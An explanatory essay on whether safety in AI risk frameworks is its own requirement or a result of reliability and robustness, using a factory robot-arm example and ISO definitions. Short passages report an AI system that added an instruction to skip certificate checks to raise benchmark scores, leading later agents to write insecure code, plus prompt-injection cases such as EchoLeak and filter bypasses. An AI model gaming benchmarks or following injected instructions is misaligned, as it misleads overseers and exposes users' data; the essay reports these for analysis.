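# Is safety a basic requirement for AI systems, or a result of reliability and robustness?

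## The disagreement and the basic terms

Frameworks for managing the risks of artificial intelligence usually list qualities that an AI system should have. These often include fairness, transparency, security, reliability (roughly, performing as specified under the specified conditions) and robustness (maintaining that performance when conditions change). Writers agree less about safety, meaning freedom from intolerable risk of harm. Some list it separately, while others leave it out because they expect it to follow once the other qualities are in place.

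Steimers and Schneider (2022), in *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, left safety out of their list of AI-specific risk sources. They worked at the Institute for Occupational Safety and Health of the German Social Accident Insurance, and they wanted a list that people could work through when assessing a system. They found that other work often addressed safety directly. They responded that "this property or basic requirement is a result of a reliable and robust system", and that such a system results in turn from requirements on various smaller items. They made this point in a single sentence and presented it as their own understanding.

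They considered safety important, since the purpose of their work was to prevent accidents. In a conference talk later that year, *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Steimers (2022) showed a slide titled "Ethical and safety aspects" that sorted the risk sources into two groups, "Ethical aspects" and "Reliability and robustness". Safety appears in the slide's title but has no group of its own, and reliability and robustness take its place.

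### How the remark came about

The list had a forerunner in *Sources of Risk and Design Principles of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Steimers and Bömer, 2021), which argued that the growing number of accidents involving AI showed that the classical design principles of safe systems needed to be adapted. A year later, Steimers and Schneider judged that this work left out important matters, including security, and described each risk source too briefly.

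Steimers and Schneider first listed things that can go wrong, drawing on research debates about explainability, privacy, fairness, automation and attacks on models. They then turned to quality assurance, in particular a survey of practical methods by Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021). They worked backwards from such methods to the problems those methods address, and checked whether each problem was already on their list.

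Steimers and Schneider next considered certification, checking whether their risk sources covered the requirements. They drew on current work in an ISO/IEC standards group and on a comparison by Mock, Schmitz and colleagues (2021). *Management System Support for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* had compared a draft international standard for managing AI with three European documents: the assessment list of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, the Commission's proposal for an AI regulation, and a catalogue of criteria for AI cloud services from the German Federal Office for Information Security. Steimers and Schneider concluded that their technical list was complete so far but differed from the other work partly in terminology and partly in content, and they gave safety as their example.

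The documents in that comparison do not share a scheme, so the 2022 list could not depart from one. The High-Level Expert Group made "technical robustness and safety" one of its seven requirements, which covers general safety, accuracy, reliability and resilience to attack. The German office's catalogue has a heading for reliability and another for security and robustness, but none for safety. In their own analysis, Mock and colleagues put robustness under reliability and grouped safety with security under one heading. They noted that the terminology varies between the documents and that precise definitions are missing in places.

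Finally, Steimers and Schneider compared the list with recent fatal accidents and found one gap, the system's hardware. They asked only whether the list would have covered the technical deficiencies that investigators had found, so the check could reveal a missing technical cause but could not settle whether safety belongs on the list.

Steimers and Schneider used the word "result", which is looser than "emergent". An emergent property depends on how the parts of a whole interact with each other and with their surroundings, and no part has it alone. A result can be emergent, but it can also be a property that an engineer could calculate from the parts, such as weight. Reading emergence into their remark therefore adds a claim they did not make.

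### The robot arm and the vocabulary of risk

Suppose a robot arm shares a workspace with people on a factory floor. A camera monitors the space around the arm, a neural network detects from the images whether a person is near, and a controller stops the arm if so. Steimers and Schneider mention a similar case. If a collaborative robot's software is too uncertain about a prediction, it could ask a human to check, but the arm would first have to move into a safe state.

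According to Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, the EU's AI Act and Machinery Regulation lay the foundation for using AI in safety components of this kind. They require risk management, quality management and technical documentation for an assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that checks products against the rules. The camera is meant to protect people, but it can also create risks, for example if workers step closer to the arm because they trust the camera. *Evaluating User Safety Aspects of AI-Based Systems in Industrial Occupational Safety*, a review of research on such applications, separates those that inherently introduce new risks from those that do not.

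The definitions of harm, hazard and risk below follow ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for standards writers usually known as Guide 51. The guide does not define risk source, specification or failure, so those terms have their common engineering meanings here.

| Term | Meaning | In the robot example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury or damage to people, property or the environment | The arm breaks a worker's wrist |
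| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The moving arm |
| Risk | The combination of the probability of a harm and its severity | How likely a broken wrist is, taken together with how bad it is |
| Risk source | A feature of a system, its development or its use that can give rise to risk, alone or with others | Training images that show hardly anyone kneeling |
| Specification | The statement of what a system must do and under which conditions | In normal hall lighting, stop the arm within half a second when someone standing or walking comes within one metre |
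| Failure | An event in which a system does not do what its specification demands | Someone walks up to the arm in normal lighting and it keeps moving |

The probability in the definition of risk has several parts. ISO/IEC name exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. Some invented figures show how these combine. Suppose a worker steps within reach of the arm 20 times per shift, the camera system misses one approach in 10,000, and in half of the missed cases the worker gets out of the way. The expected number of collisions per shift is then

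20 × 1/10,000 × 1/2 = 0.001,

or one collision in a thousand shifts. If the foreman moves a parts bin so that the worker has to step in only 10 times, the expected number halves, although the camera is exactly as good as before. A slower arm would reduce the severity of a collision, again with no change to the camera.

Not everyone defines risk this way. The general risk management standard ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and that effect can be good or bad. Steimers and Schneider mention that definition but use the one from Guide 51, as is usual in occupational safety. Mock and colleagues found a similar split in the documents they examined. The Commission's proposal tied risk to people's safety, health and fundamental rights, while the draft management standard also allowed a focus on good or bad effects on the organisation. An AI system that violates someone's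 rights without injuring anybody or damaging anything would therefore count as harmful under the proposal but not under Guide 51. The UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) keeps its own lexicon of risk terms because several definitions of risk, hazard and harm coexist.

"Specification" can also mean two things. The written specification is the text the buyer and developer agreed on, and the intended specification is what the buyer wanted. In the example, the written specification covers only people who stand or walk. If a technician kneels beside the arm to pick up a screw and the arm keeps moving, the system has failed under the intended specification but not under the written one.

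Machine learning makes this gap harder to close. Steimers and Schneider point out that developers derive such a model from data rather than from their reading of a specification, and that a complete specification is very hard to write. Other researchers had listed incomplete specification as a risk source. Steimers and Schneider instead listed the complexity of the task and the environment, which they regarded as the cause of incomplete specification.

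They treated safety in much the same way. In both cases they listed the underlying causes instead of the outcome. This is sensible for a checklist, because an assessor can act on causes, and listing the outcome as well would count the same problem twice. But it works only if the listed causes cover every way the outcome can happen. For safety, that means any harm a system does to someone must result from a lack of reliability or robustness.

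### Requirement and property

A requirement is a demand someone places on a system, while a property is something the system has. The half-second stop is a requirement when it is in the purchase contract. It is a property when an engineer times the arm and finds that it stops within half a second. If the brake wears out, the arm loses this property, but the requirement remains. The arm can also have properties that nobody demanded, such as a low hum. Mock and colleagues likewise distinguish "product properties" from the "product-related requirements" that concern them.

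Safety can be both a basic requirement for a system and a property of it. For example, a factory's operator may require that a robot arm pose only a tolerable risk to the people near it. Whether the arm meets that requirement is a property of the arm in that particular hall, with those particular workers. Steimers and Schneider's phrase "property or basic requirement" therefore makes sense.

"Safety is a requirement" and "safety is a result" do not contradict each other, because a result can be required. A car buyer may insist on low fuel consumption, which results from the car's weight, engine and shape. The disagreement is about whether a separate safety requirement adds anything to the requirements for reliability and robustness. If every system that meets those requirements is safe, the safety requirement is at most a reminder. But if such a system can still expose people to intolerable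 risk, the safety requirement rules out systems that the other requirements allow.

### Four positions and what hangs on them

Those who treat safety as its own requirement would list "no intolerable risk to people near the arm" alongside the demands on detection and stopping. Others count safety as part of reliability, or of dependability (the umbrella term in computer engineering for reliability, availability, safety and related attributes), so not hurting people is part of what makes an arm reliable. Steimers and Schneider hold that safety results from reliability and robustness, so the people near the arm are safe if the camera, the network and the brake work as specified and keep working in bad light. On the emergent view, safety is a property only of the arm, camera, workers, floor plan and shift routine together in use, so nobody can find it by inspecting the camera.

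The emergent view appears in work on medical AI. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, a study of AI in healthcare, describes safety as emerging from sources of risk and sources of resilience together. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, takes a similar view, but of risk rather than safety. It traces risk to the interaction of technology, user and environment, not necessarily to a single point of failure.

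The choice matters in practice because Steimers and Schneider want assessors to work through the list of risk sources, analysing each one for the system at hand and choosing measures against it. A source missing from the list may well go unanalysed and untested, with nobody responsible for it. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (2022) warns that without a detailed account of the risks specific to these systems, assessors may identify only harms that are easy to measure, and malicious actors can exploit the gaps.

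Suppose the factory workers have learned that the arm always stops, and have begun to reach past it to save time. An assessor who works through reliability and robustness will test detection rates, poor lighting, dirty lenses and faulty chips, and will send the findings to the developer and the hardware supplier. An assessor who starts by asking what could injure a person is more likely to notice the reaching, and also the sharp part in the gripper, which would cut someone however well the camera worked. A careful assessor could also find the reaching by using Steimers and Schneider's list, because they place it inside a full risk assessment, which has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. But the assessor would then find it through the wider assessment, not through the entries on reliability and robustness.

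The difference also shows when researchers combine lists. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gathers existing frameworks into one database and sorts their risks into domains with 24 subdomains. One domain is called "system safety, failures, & limitations". The database also includes Steimers and Schneider's 2022 list, which MIT AI Risk Repository's *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2025) presents as the fourteenth framework. Someone who searches the database for safety will therefore find it as a category, but Steimers and Schneider's own scheme has no entry with that name.

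The list of things safety depends on also affects who is responsible for it. The network's developer can be responsible for the detection rate and the brake's maker for the stopping time, but neither decides how fast the arm runs on a busy day or where the parts bin stands. If safety also depends on those things, the factory has to put someone in charge of them.

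## Reliability and robustness, and how they differ

Whether safety results from reliability and robustness depends on how broadly those two terms are defined. Engineers define reliability fairly exactly. Robustness is a looser term, and standards writers disagree about whether it is part of reliability or goes beyond it.

### Reliability as a probability

ISO/IEC 25010 (ISO, 2023), a quality model for software and other computing products, defines reliability as a product's capability to perform specified functions under specified conditions for a specified period without interruptions or failures. Calling the robot arm's camera reliable therefore means little until someone states what it must detect, in what surroundings and for how long.

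Engineers turn this into a number. Let T be the time at which a system first fails. Its reliability at time t is the probability that it has not yet failed, provided that conditions stay as specified:

R(t) = P(T > t).

The software vendor Squoring quotes a matching definition from the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which software reliability is the probability that software will not cause a system failure for a specified time under specified conditions.

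The simplest case is a constant failure rate, λ. Divide the time t into n short intervals. A system that is still working fails in the next interval with a probability of about λt/n, so it survives all of them with a probability of about (1 − λt/n)^n. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches

R(t) = exp(−λt).

At a failure rate λ of 0.001 per hour, the reliability over 100 hours is exp(−0.1), or about 0.905, so about 905 out of 1,000 such systems would run for 100 hours without failing. The mean time to the first failure is 1/λ, or 1,000 hours, but only about 37% of the systems would last that long.

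A constant failure rate means that a system that has run for a year is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. This is wrong for a brake, which wears. ISO/IEC 25010 notes that software does not wear out. It fails because of faults in its requirements, design or implementation, or because its context changes. A fault has no effect until an input triggers it. Suppose the arm's network tends to miss people in dark overalls who walk past dark pallets. If the factory starts issuing dark overalls, λ rises, although nobody has changed the software.

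The rate can also fall as developers fix problems. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed 479 disengagements, when a self-driving car under test on California's public roads left autonomous mode. The data covered four companies from December 2017 to November 2019. Using a model that let the rate per mile change over time, they found that the rate fell for Cruise and Pony AI but showed no clear trend for Waymo or Zoox. A formula with a fixed λ would therefore have been wrong for at least two of the four companies. They also point out that the "time" in a reliability figure can be miles, task-hours or the number of times an AI agent calls a tool.

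In a draft on AI reliability, BIS, India's standards body, distinguishes testing from estimating reliability. Testing checks whether a system's output matches the expected output. A reliability estimate uses test results and failure logs to determine how confident one can be that the system will run without failure for a given period, so a good test score alone does not establish reliability.

Some definitions leave out the time and the conditions. Electropedia's *reliability* (2020), an entry written for the Internet of Things, defines reliability as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". Such variety is normal in this field. ISO's (2022) vocabulary of trustworthiness keeps more than one definition of some characteristics for different domains.

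### Beyond reliability, or inside it

In *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, Steimers and Schneider took their definitions of reliability and robustness from a draft of ISO/IEC 22989, an AI terminology standard that ISO (2022) later published. By these definitions, a reliable system must maintain its performance under specified conditions for a specific period, while a robust system must maintain it under any circumstances of use. Because robustness also includes stability against bias and errors, they called it an extension of reliability. For AI, they took robustness to mean that a system performs as well on new data as on data from its training or typical operation.

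The AI quality model in ISO/IEC 25059 has the opposite arrangement, with robustness as a sub-characteristic of reliability, according to the summary *ISO 25059*. ISO is preparing a second edition to replace the one from 2023, and voting on the draft closed in March 2026. In the draft, which CEN, the European standards committee, circulated as *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), robustness remains under reliability, beside faultlessness, availability, fault tolerance and recoverability, and safety has its own heading.

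This arrangement seems odd because it makes robustness part of reliability, even though robustness seems to cover more. The draft defines robustness as the degree to which an AI system maintains its correctness "under any circumstances", but its definition of reliability, taken from ISO/IEC 25010, covers only specified conditions.

Another draft, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (ISO, 2025), on statistical tests for neural networks, makes a distinction that removes most of the conflict. It splits robustness according to a system's intended domain of use. For a program that transcribes German as spoken in Germany, handling a cheap microphone or people talking in the background is in-domain robustness, while handling Austrian German is out-of-domain robustness. In-domain robustness is part of reliability, since the conditions the program was designed for include rare and awkward ones. Out-of-domain robustness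 is an extension of reliability in Steimers and Schneider's sense.

Recent surveys mostly present such qualities side by side. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls robustness and safety "related but distinct" and describes robustness as remaining reliable under non-ideal conditions, which is close to Steimers and Schneider's view. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists reliability with safety, security, fairness, privacy and transparency. Pan and colleagues instead agree with ISO/IEC 25059 in treating robustness as a dimension of reliability.

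Nobody can test a system under "any circumstances", so ISO's draft on neural networks requires developers to name at the outset the disturbances that the system should withstand. One method it describes is to measure performance with and without the disturbance and compare the drop with a threshold chosen in advance. Suppose a detector finds 99.9% of people in clear air and 97% in dust, and the threshold is one percentage point. The drop is 2.9 points, so the detector is not robust to dust. A detector that finds only 60% of people in either condition would pass, because its performance does not drop.

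### Faults, shifts and attacks

People use "robustness" for at least three abilities, and a system can have any one of them without the others.

Fault tolerance concerns failures inside the system. ISO/IEC 25010 defines it as a product's capability to operate as intended despite hardware or software faults. The arm would be fault tolerant if one of its two cameras could fail and the other still detected everyone. Older wording from ISO/IEC 9126-1, quoted by Squoring, also covers violations of the software's specified interface, such as input in a format the program was never meant to receive. A less obvious case is moving a neural network to a different chip, which can change the precision of its arithmetic. ISO's draft on neural networks recommends checking afterwards whether the network still meets its thresholds.

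Tolerance of data shifts concerns changes outside a system whose parts all work. A shift may introduce something new, such as dust, or only change the proportions of what is already there. ISO gives the example of a speech recogniser designed for equal numbers of men and women but used by a group that is 80% male. If it gets 90% of words right for men and 98% for women (invented figures), its overall accuracy falls from 94% to 91.6%, even though the new group includes no unfamiliar kind of voice. For this reason, Qi and colleagues connect robustness under natural shifts with performance on the worst-served group, which an average can hide.

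ISO's draft on neural networks counts tolerance of deliberate attack as in-domain robustness when the attack consists of slightly altered inputs designed to produce a wrong answer. ISO/IEC 25010, however, puts the ability to keep operating under attack, which it calls resistance, under security. Steimers and Schneider also treat attacks as a security matter, but they place them among the risk sources that affect reliability and robustness.

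It makes sense to classify attacks under security, because the failure rate in ordinary use doesn't predict how often they will succeed. Suppose one clothing pattern in a million makes the arm's network overlook the person wearing it. Workers will almost never wear that pattern by chance, so the failure hardly affects R(t). But a saboteur who discovers it can print it on a vest and get past the camera every time. How often this happens depends on who wants to do harm and what they can get hold of. Attacks also require different defences. Qi and colleagues group security with privacy because both rely on access policies, encryption and monitoring.

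But ordinary security engineering does not cover every attack on a learned system. Steimers and Schneider distinguish inputs that disrupt a running program, such as those that cause a buffer overflow, from inputs that make a model compute a poor result while the software runs normally. To improve resistance, ISO suggests vulnerability scanners, secure coding and regular updates. These help against buffer overflows, but a scan of the arm's code would not detect that the printed vest can fool the network, because the weakness is in what the network has learned.

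Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read, is just as hard to classify. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Copilot is meant to read email, so the message was both an ordinary kind of input and an attack. A framework that lists robustness and security separately therefore needs a rule for which one covers it.

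### Two cameras on the factory floor

Suppose the arm's camera is specified for daylight and clear air, and it never misses anyone in those conditions. Then a nearby grinding machine fills the air with dust, and the camera stops detecting people. The camera is still perfectly reliable by its specification, which doesn't cover dusty conditions, but it is not robust to dust.

The factory's manager would probably object to calling such a camera reliable, since the intended specification surely included the air in a real factory. If the buyer and the maker now add "including grinding dust" to the contract, the same camera becomes unreliable without any physical change. The boundary between reliability and robustness therefore depends on the wording of the specification.

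Now suppose the factory buys a camera that copes with dust but is inconsistent. A worker walks up to the same spot 100 times in clear air and 100 times in dust, and the camera detects her 97 times in each condition. A network with fixed weights normally gives the same answer to the same image, but sensor noise differs slightly between recordings of the same scene, which can change the answer in borderline cases. Dust doesn't lower the detection rate, so the camera passes the test for robustness to dust. But if there are 20 approaches per shift and misses are independent, the probability of a shift without a miss is 0.97^20, or about 0.54.

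The inconsistent camera also fails Electropedia's definition, which requires only consistency. Pan and colleagues recommend measuring consistency directly, by how often all of several repeated trials succeed. They divide reliability into six dimensions, including consistency and safety.

The inconsistent camera is also a problem for the claim that robustness extends reliability, which would imply that every robust system is reliable. The claim is true if a robust system must keep meeting its specification, but false if it only has to perform about as well as before, which is what a test of the drop in performance measures. Anyone who wants to derive safety from robustness needs the first meaning, because a camera that keeps missing workers at the same rate does not protect them.

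### Why the conditions are hard to specify

With conventional software, a tester can often find the edges of the specified conditions. If a controller has to cut the power at speeds above 250 millimetres per second, the tester tries 249, 250 and 251. Steimers and Schneider point out that this method, boundary value analysis, is hard to apply to AI because the range of possible states is so large and complex. Describing a factory floor by ten attributes, such as lighting, clothing and posture, with five settings each, gives 5^10 combinations, almost ten million, and the developer may have left out an attribute that matters. According to Steimers and Schneider, it is often impossible to completely define the boundaries of the environments in which AI works.

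A specification may say "adults in normal hall lighting", but the network learned from particular pictures of particular adults. Where training data is dense, a classifier's distance from its decision boundary, the line at which its answer changes, can serve as a measure of confidence. Steimers and Schneider explain that where there is little or no data, this distance does not show whether the prediction is reliable. The network can therefore give a wrong answer with high confidence about someone who meets the written conditions but is unlike anyone in the training pictures.

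Reliability figures also depend on the system staying the same over the period they cover. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence of reliability expires when the model, its tools or the documents it draws on change. This is a particular problem for systems that modify themselves. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno (2026) in which an AI system rewrote another AI agent's instructions to improve that agent's results on a benchmark. Some of the benchmark's tasks used self-signed security certificates, and the system added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction. Even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark, they wrote insecure code on harmless new tasks, which tests of the original version could not have revealed.

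General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have no complete specification. Their developers can state some requirements, such as refusing certain requests, but users decide what to ask for. A user may want a contract summarised, a program repaired or a eulogy written, in any language and with any documents attached. No list of conditions covers all these uses, and for many tasks nobody has settled what counts as a failure.

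The definition of failure can change a system's success rate considerably. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it is invalid, and they count it as a success when a system recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the question to a human. Suppose a model is given 100 questions. It answers 70 correctly with sound reasoning, 20 correctly with invented premises, and 5 incorrectly, and it passes the other 5 to a human because it recognises that its reasoning is incomplete. Its success rate is 90% if success means a correct answer, but 75% by Pan and colleagues' rule.

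People can write a specification for a particular deployment. An airline that uses a chatbot to answer questions about fares can list the questions it should handle and check its answers against the fare rules. Pan and colleagues cite Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares, which is a failure under any sensible specification of that service. For AI agents, they propose something like a junior employee's operating procedure, with permitted tools, prohibited actions and conditions for stopping or asking for help. A reliability figure from such tests applies only to the exact configuration the company tested, so another company building a different service on the same model has to produce its own.

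## What different fields mean by safety

Whether safety results from reliability and robustness also depends on what counts as safe. In *Analysing Safety*, Möller (2005) complained that researchers had studied safety extensively but developed little theory of the concept, and that they often defined it only indirectly, through the procedures of safety engineering. AI developers have since added their own meanings.

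Whether each of the following three cases is a safety problem depends on the definition of safety. A clinic's booking assistant reveals a patient's diagnosis to another patient. An airline's chatbot refunds a customer 40 euros too little. A general-purpose model writes correct code for someone who uses the code to shut down a hospital's computers.

### Freedom from intolerable risk

Product and machinery standards follow ISO/IEC's Guide 51 in defining safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. IEC, the electrotechnical body that produces the guide with ISO, uses the same wording in a vocabulary entry and adds that people should define intolerable risk case by case. A safe product can therefore still hurt someone. *Risk and Safety*, a customer guide from the sensor maker Keyence, says that some tolerable risk remains even in things that count as safe. An early edition of Guide 51 (ISO/IEC,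 1990) also said that there can be no absolute safety.

That edition defined safety as freedom from "unacceptable" risk of harm. The change to "tolerable" made little difference, because the current guide treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms, as SFRP (2022), the French radiation protection society, noted in a presentation. Electropedia's *tolerable risk* (2013) defines a tolerable risk as one that society accepts in a given context based on its current values, so whether a risk is tolerable can change with those values.

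It can also change with the number of people exposed. SFRP gives the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which sets different limits on individual risk depending on how many people a carcinogen reaches. Suppose a chemical gives each exposed person a 1 in 10,000 chance of cancer. Among 1,000 factory workers, the expected number of cases is 0.1. Among 10 million people who drink the chemical in their tap water, it is 1,000. A regulator might tolerate the chemical in the factory and ban it from the water, although each person faces the same risk.

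The same applies to the robot arm in the earlier example, which hit someone once in 1,000 shifts. If the authorities decide to tolerate only one collision in 10,000 shifts, the arm becomes unsafe even though neither it nor its reliability has changed. To meet the new limit by improving the camera alone, the maker would have to cut the miss rate from one in 10,000 approaches to one in 100,000. The reliability the arm needs therefore depends on a prior judgement about tolerable risk.

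In the 1999 edition of the guide, ISO/IEC similarly warned readers not to treat quality as a synonym for safety. They added that a standard may still need quality requirements to ensure that products consistently meet the safety requirements.

One objection to this definition is that people accept risks partly for the benefits, which have nothing to do with safety. Most people accept that firefighters enter a burning house to rescue a child, but they wouldn't call the rescue safe. Everyday language also suggests that safety is a matter of degree. Max Boholm, Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson (2015) found, according to an abstract reprinted on barfblog, that people frequently use "safe" in comparative forms, such as "safer". A regulator, however, has to decide whether a product may go on sale, so a line between safe and unsafe is useful even if its position is a matter of judgement.

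### When nobody knows the probabilities

Guide 51's definition of risk includes a probability, but that probability is often unknown. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) therefore argued that safety involves more than low risk. It used decision theory's distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, as in roulette, and uncertainty, where they aren't, as in choosing between two dinner parties. Designers mostly face uncertainty, especially about how people will respond to a new product. Drivers with better brakes, for example, have driven faster or braked later.

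Suppose a factory is choosing between two cameras for its robot arm. One missed 100 of a million test approaches, and the other missed one of 10,000. The best estimate for both is one miss in 10,000, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 12,300 to 1 in 8,200 for the first camera and from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800 for the second. If safety depends only on risk, and the factory goes by the best estimates, the cameras are equally safe. On Hansson's view, the first is the safer choice because the factory knows its miss rate more precisely.

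Hansson's main evidence is that engineers commonly build bridges to carry, say, twice their expected maximum load. The extra strength allows for heavy lorries and weak steel, whose probabilities someone may be able to estimate. But it also guards against unknown ways of failing, human error and mistakes in the theory, and a calculation probably can't correct for its own possible errors.

Engineers also add independent barriers, so that if one fails another still protects people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) illustrates why multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities can mislead. Three safety valves in a factory hall each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. But a single fire could destroy them all. If the chance of such a fire is 1 in 100,000 (an invented figure), losing all three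 valves is about 10,000 times as likely as it would be if they failed independently.

Hansson also imagines a ship that, according to a convincing analysis, is almost certain not to sink. Lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved. He argues that a good engineer should include them anyway, because the analysis might be wrong, and the result would then be disastrous. He and Möller had made the wider case with Martin Peterson in *Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk* (2006).

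These habits do not prove that uncertainty is part of what "safety" means. An engineer may add lifeboats because the ship could still sink, even if that is unlikely, and because calculations and welds can go wrong. Some decision theorists think that probabilities can represent every kind of uncertainty. They would tell an engineer who doubts the analysis to raise the estimated probability of sinking, which might make the lifeboats worth their cost. Whether or not uncertainty is part of the meaning of safety, an assessor has to ask how low a failure rate is and how good the evidence for it is.

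### A definition for machine learning

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) adapts a similar definition to learned systems. It defines safety as reducing or minimising both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge that someone could in principle obtain. The paper counts an unwanted outcome as harmful only if its severity exceeds some threshold, so a trivial error is not a safety problem. Dependability engineers also reserve the term for severe outcomes, defining safety as the absence of catastrophic failures.

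Standard machine learning already minimises one kind of risk. The developer chooses a loss function L that measures how far a model's prediction h(x) is from the right answer y, and then looks for the model h with the lowest average loss over m training examples:

(1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)].

Varshney gives several reasons why a low average error does not make a model safe. The training examples may come from a different population from the one the model is used on. Some cases may be so rare that the training data contains none, so the model's answer depends on its built-in assumptions. A long-run average is also a poor guide when a model makes only a few predictions. If a diagnostic model is wrong for 1% of patients in the long run and a doctor uses it on just ten, it will be wrong for either none of them or at least 10%. And the loss function usually measures the size of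 an error, which can be very different from the harm it does to a person.

Varshney accordingly considers safety paramount in medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing, where decisions can profoundly affect people's lives and the training data may not represent the cases that come up. A web portal that chooses its top news story can test its choices on millions of clicks, and a poor choice does little harm, so minimising the average loss is enough. Varshney and a co-author kept the severity threshold in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016).

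Varshney treats robustness as a means to safety. One way he suggests to achieve safety is to choose a model whose loss stays close to the best achievable even under the worst conditions the developer considers possible. He also recommends excluding features that do not cause the outcome, referring unusual cases to a human, and using audits, training and posted warnings. A warning can protect people without making the model more reliable or robust.

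### What chatbot developers mean

In work on language models, safety often means that a model does not produce harmful material or help people do harm. Testers may check whether it will write hate speech or explain how to make a dangerous chemical. Pu and colleagues call this behavioural safety and define it as preventing unacceptable harm from a system's outputs or actions. They group it separately from reliability, robustness and truthfulness, and distinguish it from system security.

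The definition is similar to the one in Guide 51, but the harm is less direct. A robot arm injures people by hitting them, whereas a chatbot's text does nothing until someone reads it, and often nothing until the reader acts on it. The difference is smaller for AI agents because they can use tools themselves. Qi and colleagues point out that an attack that makes a chatbot produce misleading text may make an agent run unauthorised code.

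The harm may also be what the user wants. Suppose two models each receive 100 requests for help breaking into computers. One provides working code 90 times, the other 30 times. If success means doing what the user asked, the first model is more reliable but also more dangerous.

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) defines AI safety more broadly, as helping to ensure that AI systems behave ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently and in line with human values. It lists 25 categories of harmful content and safety problems. This definition reverses Steimers and Schneider's order by making reliability one part of safety, so reliability would be necessary for safety but not sufficient.

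### AI safety as a field of research

"AI safety" is also the name of a research field, and its boundaries are in dispute. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. They find much the same idea in an influential paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues (2016), who wanted to reduce unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design.

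Other researchers define AI safety more narrowly. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) emphasised long-term risks and rare, extreme ones. Some writers go further and limit the problem to advanced AI threatening humanity's survival or taking away its power. Others treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which would exclude philosophical arguments about AI goals and many proposals for regulation.

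Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broad boundary with two arguments. First, it explains why such varied work belongs together. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what its training texts contained, so it makes little sense to assign the two problems to different fields. Second, they expect the boundary to reduce harm, because funders and policymakers would judge a project by how much harm it prevents, regardless of its method or whether the harm is catastrophic.

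Someone worried about catastrophes might reply that work on them would receive less attention in such a broad field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that this work would still come first if it prevented the most harm. Their answer assumes that people can tell which projects would do that. In practice, a funder may favor work on harms that are common and easy to count, and a narrower field could protect work on rare disasters from that bias.

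Even with this broad boundary, Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude much work on whether the power exercised through AI is legitimate, and work on explanations that people may deserve for their own sake, because neither mainly aims to reduce harm.

Robustness is one topic within this field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini treat research on attacks and shifts in data as part of an effort to measure and improve the reliability of AI components. They also include in the field work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power, where the danger comes from a capable system that pursues the wrong goal. Researchers study robustness as part of safety, but this does not settle how the two properties are related, including whether robustness is enough to make a system safe.

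### Safety and security

Electropedia defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk "to the outside" from the units under consideration. This suggests that safety protects the surroundings from the system, while security does the reverse. Chang and colleagues' definition of AI security mostly fits this distinction, since it covers protection from unauthorised use, attacks on availability and loss of integrity. It also includes accountability, because AI agents may act with a person's permissions.

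Safety and security can overlap in a single event. A saboteur who reprograms the robot arm breaches its security. If the arm then hits a worker, it is also unsafe by Electropedia's definition, which does not depend on who caused the risk. Chang and colleagues describe an attacker who uses prompt injection to get past a chatbot's content filters while extracting private training data. A company with separate teams for content and attacks would need both to deal with this.

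Privacy does not fit neatly under security, where Qi and colleagues put it. Pu and colleagues point out that even authorised use of data can threaten privacy. A hospital might keep out every intruder and still let its own staff read records they have no reason to see.

### The three cases

The table shows whether each case is a safety problem under each meaning.

| Meaning of safety | The assistant reveals a diagnosis | The chatbot refunds 40 euros too little | The model writes code for an attack on a hospital |
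|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from intolerable risk (Guide 51) | Only if the leak creates an intolerable risk of injury or damage | No, unless lost money counts as damage to property | Yes, if this is reasonably foreseeable misuse and the risk is intolerable |
| Low risk and uncertainty of serious harm (Varshney) | Yes, if the cost to the patient is high enough | No, because the cost is too low | Yes, if the cost to society counts |
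| Harmless behaviour (Pu and colleagues) | Mainly a privacy problem | Mainly a reliability problem | Yes |
| Reducing harm from AI, as a research field (Harding and Kirk-Giannini) | Yes, because loss of privacy is a harm | Yes, if the loss counts as a harm | Yes |
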